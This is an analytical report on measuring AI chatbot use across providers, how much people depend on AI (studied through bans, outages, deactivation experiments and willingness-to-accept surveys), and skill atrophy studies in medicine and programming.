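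People who pay for AI seem to be more likely than most to use several services. YipitData's *37.8% of Google Paid AI Subscribers Also Paid a Rival* (2026) used emailed receipts from 17,130 Americans who had a paid Google AI plan in the first half of 2026. Of these, 24.5% also paid for Claude, 19.3% for ChatGPT and 6.7% for Perplexity. Someone who cancelled Google's plan in February and subscribed to Claude in May would count as paying for both, so some of the 37.8% may have switched services rather than paid for two at once. The figure could also be too low, because the panel misses receipts sent to email accounts that people haven't connected to it. If paying subscribers are also the heaviest users, each provider's logs will understate intensity most for them.

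### Split intensity and switching

Suppose a consultant sends 15 messages a week to ChatGPT, 10 to Gemini and 5 to Claude. If each company defines a heavy user as someone who sends at least 25, all three will classify her as a light user, although she sends 30 in total.

This can distort estimates for a whole population. In a hypothetical town, 100 AI users each send 30 messages a week. Sixty of them use a single provider, and the other 40 divide their messages among three providers, as the consultant does. The providers therefore have 60 + (40 × 3) = 180 active accounts. The average account sends 3,000 ÷ 180 = 16.7 messages a week, and two thirds of the accounts look light, even though the town has no light users.

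Unlike user counts, message counts can be added across providers, because each message goes to only one provider. An analyst who knows the total number of messages and the number of different people can calculate the correct average per person without linking any accounts (3,000 ÷ 100 = 30). But she can't tell whether everyone sends 30 messages or a few people send hundreds.

Researchers can fill that gap by asking survey respondents to add up their own messages. Epoch AI's *Polling the Public on AI Usage* includes a question about the total number of messages sent "across all services" in the last seven days. The answers depend on memory, and the response bands are wide. The consultant's 30 messages fall in the 11 to 50 band, but so would the 15 she sends to ChatGPT. The top band, "50+", includes both someone who sends 60 messages and someone who sends 2,000.

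When a person adds a second service, the first provider's logs may show a decline while total use grows. Apptopia compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a rival chatbot app. After downloading Claude, ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT on the days they opened it. They averaged 24.9 minutes, which implies about 28.8 minutes before the download (24.9 ÷ 0.865). They also averaged 26.1 minutes in Claude, so the two averages add up to 51 minutes on a day when they used both.

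In the other three pairs of apps that Apptopia studied, people spent more time in the old app after downloading the new one. But Apptopia measured time per day on which the app was used, not per month. If someone used to use Grok for 10 minutes every day and now uses it for 20 minutes once a week, the measure doubles while total time in Grok falls by about 70%. People may also download a second chatbot when they have a big project, so their total use might have risen anyway.

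Growth at one provider is hard to interpret for the same reason. New users may be new to AI, have switched from another provider, or have added a second service. Epoch AI (2026) found that Claude's weekly share of US adults went from 3.0% to 4.4% and then 4.3% in three polls in March and April 2026. The share of adults using any service would have risen by 1.3 points if all the extra users were new to AI, and not at all if they had all switched or added a service. A poll of 2,000 people can't reliably distinguish a 1.3-point rise from no change.

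The rise is also less certain than it looks. Claude was the only service with a statistically significant increase, and a result that strong would occur by chance 4.5% of the time if its use had not grown. If Epoch AI tested ten services and none had grown, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

The UK data are clearer because they include a count of people. Between September and December 2025, the audiences of nine AI services grew by 4.1 million in total, but the number of people using any AI tool grew by only 2.2 million. The other 1.9 million, almost half of the apparent growth, came mostly from people who used more services than before. This split is approximate because the count of people also covers some smaller services that UKOM doesn't list separately.

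### Why providers' user totals cannot be added

Sensor Tower (2026), a company that estimates app use, reports that ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users in May 2026. The American Bazaar, citing a report from the same company, gives worldwide totals of 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These totals add up to 2.0 billion, but the number of different people could be between 1.1 billion and 2.0 billion.

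Monthly totals also double-count people who switch services. If 100 people leave ChatGPT for Gemini in the middle of a month, both services have 100 monthly users and the sum is 200, even though nobody used both at the same time. A weekly total would contain fewer of these duplicates.

The companies' own totals are even harder to combine, because they define users differently:

- *Period.* Google reports monthly users of Gemini. OpenAI reports weekly users of ChatGPT, 900 million of them in February 2026. In its data on adoption by region, OpenAI counts only people who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month, so someone who used ChatGPT only on the 10th isn't counted.
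- *Accounts.* As The Decoder reports, OpenAI acknowledges that its weekly count may be slightly too high because one person can have several accounts or devices.
- *Source.* Google puts the Gemini app's monthly users at over 900 million, about a third more than Sensor Tower's estimate. The dates and definitions may differ, but a gap of that size would matter in any sum.
- *Devices.* Comscore found that 54.3 million Americans used AI assistants on mobile devices in December 2025 and 83.0 million on desktop computers. The number who used them on either is between 83.0 million and 137.3 million.

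Market shares can also count the same person more than once. The American Bazaar reports that ChatGPT has 46% of the market, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Dividing each service's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion in all three cases, so the shares appear to be percentages of the summed user counts, not of distinct people. In the Ipsos poll, ChatGPT had 36% of the summed uses (31 ÷ 85), but 62% of AI users had used it (31 ÷ 50).

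A service can therefore lose market share without losing any users. According to Blacker, ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, which Fortune (2026) called a hit to OpenAI. The market grew by 152% in that time. If Blacker measured that growth in daily users, which is how Apptopia measures the shares, then for every 100 daily users in the January 2025 market, ChatGPT had 69.1 at the start and 0.453 × 252 = 114 a year later, a rise of 65%.

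### Building one estimate

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and an analyst wants to know how many of them use a chatbot each week and how many messages they send.

1. *Fix the definition.* A user is an adult who sent at least one message to a chatbot in the past seven days, for work or private purposes. Reading a search summary doesn't count. Every source has to match this definition or be adjusted to it.

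2. *Take reach and overlap from a survey.* In a national survey, 45% of adults report using a chatbot, which is 4.5 million people. The shares for the separate services add up to 72%, so the average user has 72 ÷ 45 = 1.6 services.

3. *Take intensity from logs.* The providers' data show an average of 20 messages a week per active account. If people have one account with each service, they send 1.6 × 20 = 32 messages each, or 144 million in total.

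4. *Take unreported use from a tracked panel.* The panel's members answer the same survey, so researchers can look for chatbot use among people who answered no. They find it for 10% of them. That adds 10% of 5.5 million, or 550,000 people. These people send only about 4 messages a week each, or 2.2 million in total.

5. *Combine the results.* The country has 5.05 million users, or 50.5% of adults. They send 146.2 million messages a week, or 29 each.

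6. *Repeat the calculation with low and high values.* Changing one input at a time shows which one matters most.

| Input | Low, central and high values | Users | Messages per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who report use | 43%, 45%, 47% | 4.9 to 5.2 million | 28.7 to 29.2 |
| "No" answers that are wrong | 4%, 10%, 20% | 4.7 to 5.6 million | 26.5 to 30.7 |
| Services per user | 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 | No effect | 25.4 to 32.5 |
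| Messages per account | 12, 20, 28 | No effect | 17.5 to 40.4 |

Unreported use is the main source of uncertainty about the number of users. Uncertainty about intensity comes mainly from the number of messages per account, which has a wide range because the analyst may have only a worldwide average from one or two companies. The survey's margin of error matters much less for both estimates, though it is often the only uncertainty that a pollster publishes.

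Setting every input to its least favourable value gives a range of 4.5 to 5.8 million users, who send between 14 and 48 messages each. These are outer limits, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A fair summary is that about half of adults use a chatbot each week, and that they probably send between 18 and 40 messages each.

The ranges in the example are invented, and different ones could change the ranking. For example, if providers published exact message totals for the country, the analyst could divide the total by the number of users and would no longer need the last two rows. The table also leaves out a weakness of the tracked panel. The panel can show that someone who answered no did use a chatbot, but it can't disprove a yes, because that person may have used an untracked phone.

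The same procedure would work for delegated tasks instead of messages, but only if providers classified delegation the same way, which they don't.

### Checking the estimate against another source

Before publishing an estimate, an analyst can check it against data she didn't use to produce it. The Ipsos poll and Comscore's audience figures allow such a check for the United States. The table converts the Ipsos shares into numbers of people, using a population of 267 million adults. For Comscore, the lower limit is the larger of the mobile and desktop audiences, and the upper limit is their sum.

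| Service | Ipsos, past week, March 2026 | Comscore, past month, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 83 million | 56 to 91 million |
| Copilot | 29 million | 33 to 44 million |
| Gemini | 56 million | 13 to 25 million |

The figures for ChatGPT and Copilot are compatible. The ChatGPT figure is near the top of the range, although a weekly figure should be lower than a monthly one. Growth between December and March could explain this, as could use on devices that Comscore doesn't track.

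The survey's figure for Gemini is more than twice the highest number consistent with Comscore's data. Most of the gap comes from people who had used Gemini only through search or other Google products. The 39% who had typed a question on Gemini's own site or app amount to about 22 million people (0.39 × 56 million), which is within Comscore's range. Averaging the two sources without this check would give a number that matches neither source's definition of a user.

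### Ways to close the gap

Researchers could get better data in at least four ways:

| Approach | Cost | Privacy risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common reporting definitions | Low, since providers already hold the data | Low, if they publish only large groups | Providers still choose their own definitions |
| Data donation | Moderate, and rises with each donor | High if donors share whole conversations, low if they share only counts | Researchers have large collections, but mostly from ChatGPT |
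| Private matching of user lists | Cheap to compute, hard to negotiate | Low if only totals come out | The method exists, but AI providers do not appear to use it to count shared users |
| An independent body | High, with a permanent panel and staff | Moderate, since one organisation holds many people's records | The UK has one for websites and apps |

The easiest improvement would be for providers to adopt common definitions. Each could publish, for the same week and for each country, its number of active adult users and the total number of messages they sent. In the invented country, this would remove the largest source of uncertainty about intensity. People who use several providers would still be counted more than once, so analysts would still need a survey to estimate the number of people. Providers also have a reason to resist, because a monthly count is always at least as large as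 a weekly one and is better publicity.

A more ambitious version would also publish what people use AI for. *How Are We Really Using AI?*, a blog post about the first large log studies, proposes an "AI trends" service modelled on Google Trends, with data from all the major chatbot providers. It cites Clio, Anthropic's system for grouping conversations without anyone reading them, as evidence that this is technically possible. But Clio works within one company. Pooling topics across providers would show what people ask about, but not whether the same person used more than one provider.

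**Data donation** can show how individuals divide their use among providers. Providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let users download their own history, and a donor could give researchers the files from all three. The Rutgers collection and the one by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella contain only ChatGPT histories, so neither can show how many donors also use other chatbots. Extending such a project to other chatbots would cost less than starting a new one. Paying 2,000 people an extra $20 each for their other histories would cost $40,000, plus staff and secure storage.

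Whole histories are very revealing, and they include information about people who never agreed to take part, such as Dana's landlord. But researchers don't need the text to measure split intensity. A program on the donor's computer could extract the date and number of messages and send only those. Work accounts are a harder problem because the employer often owns the history, and the employee may have no right to donate it.

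**Private matching** lets two providers count the users they share without showing each other their lists. Cryptographers call the technique *private set intersection*, and Google published free software for one version of it in 2019. In a simple form, each provider turns every user's email address into a number and raises it to a secret power. The providers exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power and shuffles them. An address on both lists ends up as the same number, because the order of the powers makes no difference. If the address is 3 and the secret powers are 2 and 5:

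(3²)⁵ = 9⁵ = 59,049

(3⁵)² = 243² = 59,049

The providers then count the numbers that appear on both lists. (Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after a division, which makes it impractical to work back to the address.)

Matching accounts by email address misses people who use a different address for each service. Dana signs up for ChatGPT with her own email and uses Copilot through her employer's, so she would count as two people. Suppose two providers have 3 million and 2 million users, including 1 million who use both, for a total of 4 million people. If only 60% of the shared users gave both companies the same address, the match would find 600,000 of them and the estimate would be 4.4 million. Researchers could correct this by surveying people about whether they use the same address for both services.

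Totals can also leak information. A company that submitted a list with only one address would learn from the count, 0 or 1, whether that person used the rival's product. The providers would therefore need a minimum list size and someone to enforce it. They would probably also need advice on competition law, since the overlap between rivals' customers is commercially sensitive.

**An independent body** could enforce such rules or do the counting itself. UKOM, for example, sets the standards for a measurement service run by Ipsos, which combines visit counts from websites with a core panel of 10,000 people tracked across their computers, tablets and phones. Its stated aim is to count people, "not browsers or machines". Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, uses the data in its annual report on internet use. Because the service tracks the same people across devices, it can publish a total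 for all AI tools without adding up the separate audiences. That total was 26.4 million people in April 2026, according to *AI Usage Statistics* (2025), a page kept up to date by IAB UK, the advertising trade body.

The UK system still has large gaps. IAB UK notes that the AI category leaves out AI built into other products, such as Google Search and WhatsApp, as well as the Gemini and Copilot apps for iPhones. These omissions probably make both the total and the overlap too low. Small providers are also hard to measure. Claude's UK audience in December 2025 was 509,000 out of 52.6 million internet users, or about 97 people in a panel of 10,000.

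A national statistics office could go further than an industry body. It has experience linking confidential records, and in some countries it could require companies to supply them. It could also match user lists to a survey that asks about skills, jobs and unaided work, which no provider could do alone. But the office would then hold a record of who uses which AI services, and some people would object to a government having that, however strict the rules. So far, the US Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Eurostat have relied on surveys or plan to. They could take a smaller step by asking a sample of their respondents for permission to link their survey answers to their AI accounts, and anyone who objected could refuse.

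## Testing dependence through outages, bans and payment to go without

To measure dependence, researchers need to know how people manage without AI, which usage data can't show. They can study people who lose access during an outage or a ban, pay people to stop using AI, or ask people what they would lose without it.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare Italy with Austria, France and Spain using difference-in-differences. For example, if the share of users who produced something on a given day rose by 1 percentage point in Italy and by 3 points in the other countries, the estimated effect of the ban would be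 −2 points.

Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the first four working days after the ChatGPT ban with the same weekdays a week earlier and found no clear effect on overall output. On an average day, 23% of users produced something, and the ban changed this by +0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to +2.1). But people with newer accounts, whom they treat as less experienced, became about 2 points more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their code. Measured this way, these users' dependence on ChatGPT was negative. This may be because ChatGPT often gave wrong answers about code in 2023 and beginners could not spot the mistakes. Experienced users resolved slightly fewer reported problems during the ban.

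Other analyses of the same ban reached different results. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study that they have since replaced, reported a 50% fall in the likelihood of software releases in the first two business days. *Beyond Code* (2025) covered the whole ban and found that developers' productivity fell by 6.4%, then returned to its earlier level. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the studies cover periods of different lengths and define output differently.

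None of these studies measured the loss of all AI. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard were still available in Italy. More Italians also began using tools that hide a user's location. The models were much weaker than today's, so the results are a poor guide to dependence in 2026.

### ChatGPT outages

Outages are shorter than bans but much more common. Finance researchers have studied outages the most, because stock exchanges record trades to the second.

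Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Lee, in *Accounting for AI in the stock market*, puts the fall at about 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight major outages between February and August 2023. The fall was larger for companies with news just before or during an outage, which is consistent with traders using ChatGPT to digest the news. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found a similar fall of 5.6% in private investors' trading volume. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that private investors' trades usually matched an AI model's reading of the news, but not during outages.

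These results are good evidence that investors used ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they depended on it. A 6% fall in trading volume could mean that traders responsible for 6% of the volume stopped completely, or that traders responsible for 30% cut back by a fifth. Someone who postpones a trade by an hour may lose nothing. A short outage also gives people little time to adjust, so it can't show how they would cope with a month without AI.

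### When users switch to another provider

When one service fails, many of its users can open another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active chatbot users had used 2.83 platforms on average, and only 17.6% had used just one. An outage at one provider therefore measures dependence on that provider, which can be much smaller than dependence on AI as a whole.

Suppose that 1,000 people use the same chatbot and each complete 10 tasks a day. Without any AI, they would complete 6. The chatbot fails for a day, and 60% of them switch to a rival that works just as well:

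average tasks completed = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

The measured loss is 1.6 tasks per person, but the loss without any AI would be 4. A researcher who knew that 60% had switched providers could correct for this by dividing the measured loss by the share who had not (1.6 ÷ 0.4 = 4).

This correction works only if the people who switch would have lost as much as those who don't, but the people with the most to lose have the strongest reason to switch. Suppose 60% of people switch and would each have lost 6 tasks without AI, while the other 40% lose 1 each. The true average loss without AI is 4 tasks (0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1). The measured average is 0.4 (0.4 × 1), and dividing it by the 0.4 share who didn't switch gives 1.

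Switching can also hide a trend. If dependence on AI doubled from 2 tasks to 4 while the share of people who switch providers rose from 10% to 60%, the measured loss would fall from 1.8 tasks to 1.6.

Data on rivals' traffic would help researchers estimate how many people switched providers during an outage. Suppose a chatbot with 1,000 active users went down, and its rivals had 600 more active accounts than at the same time on other days. About 60% of the chatbot's users had probably switched. But this count would not show how much the switchers would have lost without AI. To measure that, researchers would need to follow the same people across providers and observe their work.

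Public evidence on switching during outages is thin. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reports a surge in searches for alternatives during a ChatGPT outage of more than ten hours, but some of the people searching may never have used one. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter's data on software developers' requests to study new model releases, and found that some new models took use away from existing ones while others increased total use. Researchers could study outages in the same way.

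*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes services, including OpenRouter, that automatically send a failed request to another provider. The user may not notice the outage, but may notice worse answers because these services don't pass the earlier conversation to the new model.

Simultaneous outages at several providers come closer to testing dependence on AI than an outage at one provider does. In *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, LeCompte describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that separates severe outages at a single provider from outages at more than one of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. If markets react more when several services fail together, the difference gives some indication of how much dependence is normally hidden because people can switch providers.

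ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026, which *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours, but that the first ChatGPT fault lasted about 34 minutes and affected only some users. Google never reported a Gemini outage, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026). Most people who wanted a chatbot that morning could probably still have found one.

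### Blocking every service

Researchers can avoid the switching problem by blocking all the main services at once. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who complied were paid at a rate of $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers could learn about the use of other services on a phone only if participants admitted it.

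The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some participants asked friends or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. How long people had held a ChatGPT account predicted the effect on loneliness, but their daily time with AI did not. Daily time may therefore be a poor guide to how much a person's life would change without AI.

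Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in working time, but people may have got less done in the same hours without AI. The experiment also left out anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and these are probably the people who depend on it most. Of the 306 people assigned to two weeks without AI, 214 (70%) completed the final survey and fully complied.

To measure dependence, such an experiment also needs to record what happens to each task. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) studied knowledge workers who went without chatbots, using a diary that could record this. Whenever participants wanted to use a chatbot, they wrote down the prompt, the difficulty of the task and how they would solve it instead. Each day they also reported any tasks they couldn't complete. If someone wanted AI for 20 tasks in a week and couldn't complete 3 of them without it, their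 dependence across the 20 tasks would be 15 percentage points, assuming they would have completed them all with AI. Trials that remove AI and test people's skills can check such reports.

### Payment to go without

A cheaper method is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI. Economists call this amount *willingness to accept* and use it to estimate *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

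Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison with about $7 billion in US revenue for four large providers. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the inputs:

$98 a month × 82 million users × 12 months = $96.4 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method and update the estimate. In March 2026 they surveyed about 1,900 users of generative AI. Each respondent received one hypothetical offer, randomly chosen between $1 and $500, to give up AI tools for a month. The researchers plotted the share who accepted at each price and used the curve to calculate the average payment users would require.

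The mean payment users wanted to go without generative AI was $124.50 a month, up from $98 in July 2025, and the median was about $11. Across 115 million users, the mean implies a total value of $172 billion a year. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, but only because the number of users had grown, as the average value per user had fallen slightly.

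The mean is far above the median because a minority of users value AI very highly, including about 12% who refused even $500. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cap every valuation at $500, so these people contribute about 0.12 × $500 = $60, or roughly half of the mean. If each of them would have needed $2,000 to give up AI, the mean would rise by 0.12 × $1,500 = $180, to about $305. The total is therefore least certain for the people who may depend on AI most. Such people would also be missing from the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, because its payment of $40 a week is only about $173 a month.

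The price also depends on which services the offer covers. Suppose a woman uses ChatGPT and Gemini, and would need $50 to go a month without any chatbot. Giving up only ChatGPT would be slightly inconvenient, so she would do it for $5, and she would give up only Gemini for $2. Those two prices add up to $7, far less than the $50 she would need to give up both. Adding up prices for single services can therefore greatly understate the value of AI, even though adding up their user counts overstates the number of AI users.

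The offer should make clear whether respondents would give up every AI tool or just one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main text says "all AI tools", but their questionnaire says "any AI tool", which a respondent could read as just one. The difference matters because the average respondent used 2.6 products. In the full analysis, people who used more products did not value AI more, which the researchers suggest may be because the tools are easy to substitute for one another.

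Offering people money to give up a single service makes more sense for social media, where they can't easily take their friends to a rival. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asked people what they would accept to deactivate Instagram for a month. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to carry out a choice for one in every 150 respondents. A similar promise would make the AI estimates more credible, but researchers would have to check that people had given up every AI service.

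Even if people honestly report how much they would need to be paid to go without AI, that amount measures something different from dependence. The café owner who can't prepare a payroll tax return without a chatbot might give up AI for $60 if an accountant would do the return for that amount. In a month with no return due, he might accept $1. An employee may ask for little because her employer would bear most of the loss. Someone who could do all her work without AI might want $200 because she enjoys using it.

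### Questionnaires about dependence

Psychologists have developed questionnaires that give each person a dependence score. Respondents usually rate statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and researchers add up or average the ratings. Many of the statements come from research on addiction. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, for example, adapted eight statements from a smartphone addiction scale.

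The Generative AI Dependency Scale has 11 items about preoccupation with AI, negative consequences and withdrawal. Its developers started with 30 items and tested them in six studies with 1,333 people in the United States and Singapore (*Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*). Wu, Ni and colleagues (2026) used expert reviews and interviews about the wording to develop a longer scale, the AIDep-22 (*Development and validation of the AI dependence scale for Chinese undergraduates*). Its 22 items cover emotional, functional and cognitive dependence, and loss of control.

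The items measure several different things. The table paraphrases examples from *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, *Generative AI dependency and perceived learning outcomes among university students* and *AI dependency and academic self-efficacy among university students*, which used these scales or shorter versions of them:

| Statement | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| AI often influences my decisions | Intensity of use |
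| I hand almost all my academic tasks to AI | Delegation |
| I feel uneasy without AI's help | Feelings about losing access |
| I have tried to use AI less but never managed it for long | Loss of control, as in addiction |
| I have difficulty completing academic tasks without AI | Dependence, as the person judges it |

Only the last statement is about the result without AI. The café owner, who rarely uses a chatbot, would probably disagree with most of the others. The copy editor, who checks every text with one, could agree with several and score higher, even though she depends on AI far less.

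Researchers usually validate a scale by checking that its items form the expected groups and that people answer them consistently. They often report consistency as *Cronbach's alpha*, which was 0.87 for the AIDep-22. A long questionnaire can reach a high alpha even if its items are only weakly related. With 22 items and an average correlation of just 0.23 between them:

alpha = 22 × 0.23 ÷ (1 + 21 × 0.23) = 0.87

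A high alpha shows that the items measure something in common, but that something could be heavy use, anxiety or a habit of agreeing with statements. Wu and colleagues also compared their scale with other measures. To find out whether the scale measures dependence in the sense used here, researchers would need to take AI away and see whether people with high scores lose more than people with low ones.

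Multi-provider use also makes questionnaire answers harder to interpret. In *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI*, 1,869 Chinese university students answered the items about the one tool they had used most in the past month. A student who relies heavily on AI could truthfully report that losing this tool wouldn't bother her, because she has another one.

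## Tracking skill atrophy with imperfect records of AI use

People can become more dependent on AI without losing any skill. Suppose a translator scores 70 out of 100 on her own and 80 with a chatbot. If a better model raises her score with the chatbot to 90, her dependence, measured as the gap between the two scores, doubles from 10 points to 20, even though she still scores 70 on her own. To track skill atrophy, researchers need to measure the same person's unaided score at least twice. To connect a fall in that score with AI, they also need to know how much the person used AI between the tests.

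### Three explanations for a low unaided score

A single test can't show whether someone who does badly without AI has lost a skill, never acquired it, or is making less effort because the help has just disappeared.

| What happened | Example | Design that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a skill once held | Dana, the data analyst, could write a database script by hand two years ago and now can't | Test experienced people without AI before and after a period of use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it |
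| Failure to acquire a skill | A trainee has always had an agent write the scripts | Randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone without it after a delay |
| Lower effort | Someone skips a sum he could do because a chatbot was answering for him a minute ago | Test people just after removing AI and again days later, and record what they skip |

The same person can be at risk of both losing old skills and failing to acquire new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that an experienced programmer is a beginner when she starts using an unfamiliar library.

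### Loss of skill among experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The clinics switched it on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

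The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% (226 of 795) of patients before and 22.4% (145 of 648) after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The clinics controlled the equipment, so the researchers knew when each doctor had AI, which researchers rarely know about chatbots. But they had no comparison group of clinics without AI to account for other changes that winter. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate,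 and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result, but the two groups may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. One clinic's rate fell from 39.7% to about 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern could be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

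Detection was also lower than before, at 25.3%, on days when the AI was on, although AI had raised detection by about 8 points on average in earlier randomised trials. Either the doctors had become less careful even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

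| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

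The trials also differ in timing, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary. This seems plausible, because the Polish doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. They may have looked less carefully on days without AI because they had got used to its help. Researchers could have tested this by removing the AI from the Polish clinics and continuing to measure detection.

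*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found that only the Polish study had direct evidence of clinicians losing skill after using AI.

### Lower effort after AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials, with 1,222 Americans in total, that tested people immediately after taking AI away. In the first trial, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, and it gave the answer to anyone who asked. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the comparison group 74%.

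Much of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could pass this check by copying answers. The exclusions removed 3% of the AI group (6 of 191) and 26% of the comparison group (43 of 163), so the comparison group lost more of its weakest members.

The second trial, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. This 6-point gap is a better estimate than the first trial's 17 points. The third trial used reading questions with 201 people and found a larger gap, 76% against 89%.

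People in the AI groups also skipped more of the final problems:

| Trial | Gap in problems solved | Gap in problems skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 17 points | 9 points |
| Fractions, second trial | 6 points | 3 points (not significant) |
| Reading | 13 points | 7 points |

Skipping would explain only about half of each gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Practice may explain some of the rest, because the comparison group had just worked through the earlier problems unaided. Participants also had little reason to try hard, since their pay didn't depend on correct answers.

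These trials are not evidence of skill atrophy, because people don't forget how to add fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Testing participants again the next day, and paying them for correct answers, would help show whether anything more than effort had changed.

### Failure to acquire a skill

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning Trio, a software library new to all of them. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. (The paper reports this as a 17% difference, but 4.15 ÷ 27 is 15%.) The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

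These programmers had never used Trio, so they didn't lose a skill. How they used AI seemed to matter. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the chatbot write all the code averaged 39%. But these groups were small, and their members had chosen for themselves how to use the chatbot.

In the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?*, software engineer Goedecke agrees that people learn less when they hand over a whole task. He objects that about half of the AI group retyped the chatbot's code instead of pasting it, which slowed them down, and that GPT-4o was already an old model. These points weaken the finding about speed more than the one about learning, because those who retyped and those who pasted had similar quiz scores. He also agrees with another critic that participants had little incentive to learn Trio. They received a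 flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible.

Goedecke's most interesting objection is that faster work may bring more practice. If programmers learn 75% as much from each task with AI, they need to do 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 times as many tasks to learn the same amount, assuming later tasks teach them as much as earlier ones. They would have time for the extra tasks if AI cut the time per task by a quarter. A one-hour experiment can't test whether the extra practice makes up for learning less from each task.

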